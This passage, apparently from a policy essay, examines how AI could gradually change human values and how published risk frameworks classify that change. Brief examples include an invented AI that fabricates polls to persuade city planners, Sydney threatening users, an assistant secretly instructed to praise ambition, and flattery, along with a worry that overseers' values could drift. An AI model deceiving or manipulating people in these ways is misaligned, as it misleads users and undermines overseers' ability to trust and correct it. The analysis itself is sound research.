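In the discussion that followed, Kulveit replied that this treats culture too much like a market. Economists usually take consumers' wants as given, but culture largely determines those wants, so whoever produces most of the culture will also shape the demand for it. Kulveit's example was anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money but still influence what some of the richest people in the world think. The critic answered that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture. Another defender of the paper said that people already produce clickbait for money, and that companies would direct their AI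 systems to do the same.

The reply seems right that demand depends on culture, but it doesn't show that demand will move in a harmful direction. Another participant doubted that a larger budget would help much. Once AI content is about as engaging as anything can be, groups that fund 1% of it might hold people's attention as well as groups that fund the other 99%, and people could then choose the content that was better for them.

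The idea that people copy those who flourish is less reassuring for values than for addictions. Someone who watches videos for fourteen hours a day is clearly doing badly. But among the advice assistant's users, people who put work first will often have more money and higher status than people who stay at home with a sick parent. If others copy those who seem to be doing well, the new ranking will spread, and we can't tell from visible success whether that ranking is good or bad.

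The same critic argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on either AI systems having the wrong goals or a small group of humans gaining power over the rest. In the second case, if a few owners of AI companies kept control of what their systems produced, humanity as a whole would still influence culture, but most people would not. It might make little difference to a user whose values had changed whether those owners or nobody had controlled the systems.

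Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's reading all of them make disempowerment worse, and people appear almost as onlookers. Jedlička thinks such passivity is unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the writers who have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Psychologists have also found that people often push back when they feel pressure on their freedom, a response known as reactance.

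Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and already regulate AI differently. In the illustrative model, the harmful variant would shrink by 5% a year in a region that held AI's share of copying at 30%, and grow by 15% a year in a region where the share was 70%. The first region might still receive a steady supply of the variant from the second.

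These are good objections to any forecast in which everything gets worse without interruption. They are weaker for value change than for unemployment, because people who lose their jobs to machines know it and can join a union, while people whose values have changed may have no complaint. Resistance would have to come from people whose values had not changed, such as parents worried about their children or churches losing members. These people often object loudly, but they would be asking those who had changed to give up something they now like.

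80,000 Hours takes the problem seriously but says the likelihood of the various scenarios is very uncertain. One counterargument it lists is that advanced AI will help people solve such problems. Another is that some forms of disempowerment might not be a catastrophe, because people could flourish in a society that well-meaning AI systems managed for them. Whether this would be a good outcome depends on how much it matters that people direct their own culture, and their culture influences their views on that question.

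### Accident, misuse or structure

Sydney's threats to users were an accident, since Microsoft did not intend them. But the wider argument doesn't require a malfunction, and much of the disagreement about it comes from different uses of the word "aligned". In replying to the critic, Kulveit used it for systems that do roughly what their developers want and approve of. A recommendation system that finds people stories they enjoy can be aligned in this sense and still help to change a culture. If "aligned" instead means serving what humanity would want after careful reflection, then any AI system that contributes to value corruption is misaligned by definition. Every case would then be a kind of accident, and calling it one would give no information about its cause.

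Misuse can make matters worse. A political movement might use AI to flood a country with its stories, or a company might use it to make people despise its rivals' products. But harmful cultural variants could also spread without anyone planning it. A government could try to prevent both problems by controlling what AI systems may produce. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state to act in their interests when it needed them less than before. Officials could also use the powers meant to protect people's values to change those values deliberately.

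The structural category fits best because no single company could keep culture under human influence. Suppose 20 companies handle 70% of all copying in the illustrative model, in equal shares of 3.5%. If one withdraws and people take over its share, AI still does 66.5% of the copying, and the harmful variant still spreads faster. Four companies would have to withdraw together to bring AI's share down to 56%, just below the threshold. Their withdrawal would not lower AI's share if their users moved to the other companies.

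This answer can change over time, however. When AI's share is only 58%, each company handles 2.9 percentage points, so a single withdrawal would lower the total to about 55%. One company's conduct would then determine which variant spread faster. Under the structural test, the risk would be structural at 70% but not at 58%, even though the companies and their incentives were the same.

Cultural selection also differs from the cases Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. The two companies selling AI companions deepened users' attachment because it was profitable. A cultural variant can spread simply because people and machines copy it, even if no one profits. Changing companies' incentives would help only if it also changed what their systems copied.

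A legal limit on AI's share of copying might do this. Under a 50% limit, the harmful variant would never overtake the beneficial one, but its number of hosts would still grow by 5% a year. Some of the new hosts would be voters and legislators, and once enough of them valued what the law was meant to hold back, they could repeal it.

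## What published risk schemes do with value change, and what is lost

A legal limit on AI's share of culture would have to pass while most voters still wanted it, so somebody would need to notice early that people's values were changing. Officials and AI companies mostly watch for the risks on their lists, and few of those lists include changes in what people care about.

### Where published schemes put value change

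*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy. The scheme has unusual official backing because over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

Value change comes up in two of their three groups. They put manipulation under malicious use, although they add that some of it is unintended, as when a product designed to hold people's attention reinforces harmful beliefs. They put loss of human autonomy under systemic risks. By their definition, autonomous people set goals that reflect values that are genuinely their own and not the result of manipulation or deception.

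That definition fits the company that secretly promoted ambition, which would appear in both groups. How it applies to an honest assistant is less clear. If nobody manipulated or deceived the ten million users who came to put their careers first, their new values may count as their own, in which case there is no loss of autonomy to record.

The evidence on autonomy is also mostly about skill, trust and dependence rather than value change. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it, but a doctor could lose some of that skill and still care about patients as much as before. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional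 attachment to it, which would be about a million people out of 700 million.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks by which remedies would work. Influence on people appears in three of its four areas. When people with bad intentions use AI to persuade others, the paper classes it as misuse. In an invented example of misalignment, an AI system thinks it knows best how to lay out a new city, so it persuades the planners and fabricates polls showing public support. It may do this because its training sometimes rewarded it for changing people's minds.

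The plan sets aside structural risks, but one of its examples of them is directly about values. If everyone relied on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, society might become stuck with its current values, which is nearly the opposite of drift. None of the other structural examples is plainly about people coming to hold different values, though the one about AI companions comes close.

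Another common scheme covers only catastrophes, which it traces to malicious use, races between AI developers, careless organisations and rogue AI systems. Deliberate manipulation fits under malicious use, and a race could explain why companies release products that change people. The scheme also includes goal drift, but only in the goals of AI systems. Changes in what people want appear mainly as a benefit, because ideal advice from AI could give people better-informed preferences.

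The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* is a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It classifies each risk separately by cause and by subject. The causal classification covers whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was expected, and whether it arose before or after release. The subject classification has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

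None of the 24 subdomains is specifically for changes in what people value. A case of value change might be classified under polluted information, influence campaigns, targeted manipulation, overreliance, loss of autonomy, or the devaluation of human effort, which includes culture becoming more uniform. Human values appear by name in only one subdomain, which covers AI systems that act against those values and uses them as a fixed standard for judging the AI.

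Two other lists do include value change. In a 2022 survey of AI's possible long-term effects, Clarke and Whittlestone gave values their own heading, alongside science, cooperation, power and epistemics (roughly, how people form beliefs). Their survey covered both good and bad effects, so they could include values without first showing that a change in them would be harmful.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists ten long-term effects of chatbots on users. One is "value & goal drift", described as a shift in a user's higher-level goals, preferences and values under prolonged exposure. Three of the paper's five authors gave Google addresses, but Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan does not include this effect.

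| Scheme | Sorting question | Where value change goes | What action follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Does the risk come from malice, malfunction or widespread use? | Manipulation under malicious use, loss of autonomy under systemic risks | Evidence for policymakers, without specific recommendations |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Which remedies would work? | Persuasion under misuse, locked-in values under structural risks | Tests of persuasive ability, but no plan for structural risks |
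| Four causes of catastrophe | Was it malice, a race, carelessness or a rogue AI? | Manipulation under malicious use, and no clear place for honest influence | Limits on access, regulation and a better safety culture |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | What caused it, and what is it about? | Scattered over about six subdomains | A public record that others can search |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | What could AI change in the long term? | Its own heading | Questions for research |
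| Mitchell and colleagues | What changes in people who use chatbots for a long time? | Its own entry | Long-term studies, and measures for developers to use in training |

The two lists that start from what AI changes have an entry for values, while the three that start from who or what is to blame do not. The repository uses both starting points but has no entry for values, probably because most of the 74 earlier frameworks it draws on lack one.

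### Hard and soft impacts

Philosophers of technology explain this gap by distinguishing hard impacts, such as explosions and poisoned rivers, from soft ones, such as changes in people's identity, relationships or morals. Policymakers tend to treat an impact as hard if people agree that it is harmful, can measure it and can trace it directly to the technology. Soft impacts seem subjective by comparison, so policymakers leave them to private judgement.

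People with coeliac disease have to avoid gluten all their lives. When patients discussed online a future pill that might replace this diet, they worried about what it would do to their identity and to the values that had become part of how they managed the disease. A medical trial would establish whether the pill worked and had side effects, but it would probably not cover these worries. Experts have similarly treated consumers' concern for natural food as a private and mistaken preference that needs no debate.

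The decline in the clinicians' skill is a hard impact. Everyone agrees that missing a tumour is bad, researchers can count the missed tumours, and the decline followed the introduction of AI. The change among the advice assistant's users meets none of the three conditions. People disagree about whether putting a career first is harmful. Most countries don't survey their citizens' values every year, and even with a good survey, researchers would struggle to separate the assistant's influence from that of a changing economy.

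Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology’s ‘soft’ impacts*, argues that soft impacts are morally ambiguous by nature, because technology and morality shape each other. A new device can change the standards by which people would have judged it. Swierstra expects soft impacts to become more prominent in affluent societies, where technology is becoming more intimate and people have the means to pursue self-realisation. An AI assistant that gives advice about marriages and careers is a good example of such intimate technology.

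Policymakers have some reason to neglect soft impacts. A liberal government has good reason to stop companies from poisoning people while letting citizens decide for themselves how much they owe their parents. Swierstra doesn't ask officials to settle such questions, and recommends an open attitude that avoids both relativism (the view that no moral outlook is better than another) and foundationalism (the view that morality rests on fixed principles). This seems wise, but officials who learned in the second year that family had become less important to the assistant's users would still not know whether to act.

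A soft impact can also get onto an official list once somebody has estimated how common it is. Bengio and colleagues include even something as seemingly subjective as emotional attachment to a machine in their discussion of autonomy, partly because OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of it. Value change may be missing from most lists because no one has produced a comparable figure.

### Nobody answers for the total

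If several teams or agencies each deal with one cause of value change, perhaps none is responsible for the whole effect. Suppose the fall of ten percentage points among the advice assistant's users had four causes. Flattery that the company had meant to remove accounts for one point, secret deals with recruiters for two, competition to keep users for three, and honest advice for four. The engineers who repair faults would find a fall of one point, and the investigators who look for misuse would find a fall of two. If people act only on falls of five points or more, nobody would act, because no single cause accounts for that much.

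However, a scheme can sort harms by cause without hiding the total. Governments attribute road deaths to drunk drivers, faulty brakes and badly designed junctions, and they still know how many people died because officials count the deaths before anyone explains them. Nobody makes a similar count of changes in values. Bengio and colleagues think many small losses of autonomy could add up and eventually affect society as a whole, but they call this highly speculative and note that researchers lack methods to detect or measure it. Better categories would not supply the count, but a category for value change might give somebody a reason to start one.

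### No threshold, and no test to go with it

Google DeepMind has tests and thresholds for manipulation but none for structural risks. Value drift therefore gets less attention in practice than a manipulative chatbot does, even if the drift has larger effects.

Moving drift into the misuse category would not solve this, because the existing tests measure what a model can do in a short period when somebody instructs it to persuade, and they would not detect drift. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks suggests a more serious pattern, although the amount of text is about the same. Similarly, an assistant might mildly favour a job offer in each of 500 conversations without any one of them looking like manipulation.

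A test for drift would have to follow people over time. If the share of people who put family first fell from 60% to 58% in a year among users of the assistant but stayed at 60% among non-users, researchers would need about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect the full fall from 60% to 50%, they would need fewer than 400 in each group, but they would have to wait five years.

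Such a study would be expensive but possible. The harder part would be finding thousands of people willing to go without an AI assistant for a year, and shielding them from friends and employers who use one. The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to twelve weeks. They point out that participants drop out of long studies, and that people who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently. Companies have years of real conversations, but most of this data is private, and it cannot by itself show that a chatbot caused a change.

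A risk classified as systemic can still be measured. Bengio and colleagues also classify job losses as systemic, and they suggest that policymakers track employment, wages and employers' demand for skills. Governments were collecting employment and wage figures long before chatbots existed. If they had also surveyed a large sample of citizens about their values every year for the past fifty years, they could now use the answers in much the same way.

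### AI that works as intended

The accident test leaves out harm from AI that does what its makers want, and other schemes built around faults might leave it out too. Suppose only one company sells an advice assistant, the advice is honest, and nobody foresaw any effect on users' values. The fall from 60% to 50% is then hard to place in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. No user set out to cause harm, so there was no misuse. The assistant behaved as its developers intended, so it was not misaligned. A mistake has to result from a fairly short series of outputs, but this change took five years.

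The remaining area is structural risk, which the plan defines in two ways. Under the first definition, a structural risk arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one system would not have prevented it. The fall does not qualify, because the company could have prevented it by redesigning its only product, so under this definition it belongs to none of the four areas. Under the second definition, a structural risk is a harm that nobody intended and that develops slowly, and the fall does qualify. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its four areas are not exhaustive, and it sets structural risks aside, so the plan would not address the fall under either definition.

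Some other schemes fit the example better. Systemic risk, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, requires only that AI is widely used, so an honest monopoly could cause it. In the repository, the cause would be an unexpected outcome, which requires no fault. The division of catastrophes into four causes fits worst, because the example involves no malice, race or rogue AI, and probably no carelessness. A scheme that sorts by cause can therefore still include harm from AI that works as intended, provided that one of its causes requires no wrongdoing or malfunction.

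### Witnesses whose values have changed

Safety work depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Developers and regulators collect incident reports, but users who are pleased that an AI led them to put their careers first will not file one. Complaints would have to come from people who had not changed, as resistance to cultural change does, and a company could easily dismiss them as family quarrels.

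The same difficulty could affect the people who supervise AI systems. Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment rests on the idea that a system avoids the problem if its overseers have all the relevant information it has and are always right when they endorse what it does. But overseers use AI assistants too, and after five years of this they might sincerely approve of advice they would once have questioned, even if they had complete information about how the system produced it.

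Researchers can check a doctor's skill against actual tumours, but for values they have at best a record of what people cared about before, which shows only that something changed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that researchers cannot conclude that a psychological state is absent just because users never mention it. Reclassifying value change would not remove this problem, which arises under every scheme. The problem also makes delay riskier. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments may adopt bad policies if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. With value change, as in the companion market, waiting may also reduce the demand for action.

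### A category of its own

The simplest fix is to add value change as a separate category. Someone could then be responsible for it, with a budget and a duty to report, much as companies have teams that handle cyberattacks. A separate category would also group cases that now look unrelated, such as a flattering chatbot, a secret advertising deal and a culture that is becoming more uniform.

Accident, misuse and structure are causes, while value change is an effect, so one case can fit two categories. The company that secretly promoted ambition would belong under both misuse and value change. If 20 of a regulator's 100 cases belonged to two categories and the rest to one, the category totals would add up to 120. Staff could avoid this by choosing one category for each case, but then some cases of value change would again be recorded only as misuse.

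The MIT AI Risk Initiative intended the domains in its repository to describe what a risk is about, but one of the seven, "Malicious Actors", describes a cause. An AI system that changes people's beliefs on behalf of a propagandist therefore goes into a different domain from one that has the same effect by accident. Entries in a list of effects can also overlap. Mitchell and colleagues have separate entries for value and goal drift, for gradual convergence in political or moral views, and for persuasion in small amounts over many conversations. If a chatbot nudged a woman over two years towards the same view of ambition as everyone else, her case could fit all three.

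### Leaving the categories alone

A sceptic could reply that labels matter much less than remedies. If developers remove flattery, regulators stop secret deals and governments restrain harmful competition, value corruption will decline whatever anyone calls it. For mixed cases in general, Google DeepMind similarly recommends combining the remedies for each area involved.

This argument is strong for causes that people already consider faults. In the example with four causes, fixing the flattery and stopping the secret deals would remove three of the ten points, and a market-wide rule might remove another three, all without a new category.

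But four points would remain, because they came from honest advice that nobody has a reason to fix. People would have to ask users what they value to discover that advice's effect and to find out whether the other remedies had worked. If a company removed all flattery and saw no change in users' values, flattery was probably not the cause. So the sceptic may be right about how to treat the known causes, but someone still has to measure the outcome.

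### The advice assistant on a grid

A second axis would record what has changed separately from its cause, so people could still sort risks by cause. The repository already has this structure, and its compilers could fix the problem by adding a 25th subdomain. The grid below uses a much smaller version of this structure, with different stories about the advice assistant in each cell.

| Cause | What people believe | How well they decide for themselves | What they value |
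|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A fault makes the assistant overstate what new jobs pay | A fault makes it give a verdict before users have thought about the question | A flattering update leaves many users convinced that their own wishes should come first |
| Misuse | The company hides how many people regret moving away for work | The company discourages users from asking anyone else, so that they keep paying | The company secretly instructs the assistant to praise ambition |
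| Structure | Every assistant sounds too certain, because users prefer certainty | Every assistant makes more of the decisions, because users like the convenience | Every assistant that people are willing to use draws them towards their careers |
| Unknown, or none of these | A survey finds that users overestimate salaries, and nobody knows why | Users have become less decisive, and nobody knows why | An honest assistant with no rivals has this effect, or nobody has found the cause |

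Nobody knows the cause in the original example, so the case starts in the bottom right-hand cell. Investigators would move it up to the misuse row if they found a secret instruction, or to the structure row if they found that every rival had the same effect. It would stay in the values column either way, so a regulator could count it in the first week and work out the cause later.

The rows still need careful definitions, because two regulators using different definitions could put the same company in different rows. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls an outcome intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. By that definition, a company that saw the trend in its surveys and carried on for profit would probably have caused it intentionally, although on the legal scale of fault the trend was only a known side effect.

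The column should cover changes that AI prevents as well as those it causes. Google DeepMind lists locked-in values, and Mitchell and colleagues list drifting values. A column for drift alone would leave out an assistant that kept its users from changing their minds.

An entry in this column should also not imply that a change was bad, because that depends on whether people judge it by their earlier values, their later values or the values they would endorse on reflection. A useful record would give the size of the change and the verdict by each of these standards. This is clumsier than a single figure for harm, but people who disagree about families could all use it.

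Of the three repairs, the second axis seems best for people who keep records, because it preserves the information about causes and lets them add up the effects. It is less useful to an engineer, who mainly needs to know what to fix. A small company might reasonably prefer a single named category, even with some double counting, if nobody there would otherwise think about values.

### Overlap and official judgement

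A grid would not eliminate overlap. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells users that people who leave their home towns never regret it. Some users believe this, move away, and after a few years care less about living near their families. The case belongs in both the beliefs column and the values column, and it may be hard to separate the two effects. This matters little if regulators count each column separately, but they could not add the columns together without counting the case twice.

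Measuring values would also require a lot of private information about people. Mitchell and colleagues discuss estimating people's scores on psychological scales from what they write to a chatbot, rather than from questionnaires. They caution that such estimates are weak approximations and that research on these scales has a western bias. A method that works for American students might give inaccurate scores for a Korean grandmother writing about duty.

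Better estimates would bring a different danger, because a company or government tracking users' values in this way would have to analyse conversations about their marriages, faith and money. A file on what each person cares about most would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them. Anonymous surveys of volunteers are safer but would miss people who don't answer them.

The most serious drawback is that officials might begin to judge citizens' values. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using long-term measures as feedback in training, so that developers can steer models towards good outcomes for users. This is fairly uncontroversial when the goal is for people to keep their skills, but if the goal is a set of values, somebody has to choose them. One government might require assistants to restore respect for family, and the next to encourage independence. A target of no change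 would not be neutral either, because it would hold people to whatever they valued when the measurements began.

Officials could limit themselves to measuring and reporting each year how the values of people who use AI assistants had changed, without setting a target or ordering a correction. This fits Ammann's standard of legitimacy, since people who know about a trend are better able to resist it. The reports would still have some influence, because a user who reads that half of all users now put their careers first may decide that this is normal. Officials would also have to choose which values to ask about. If the survey covered only family and career, an assistant that made people less patient with strangers could go unnoticed for years.
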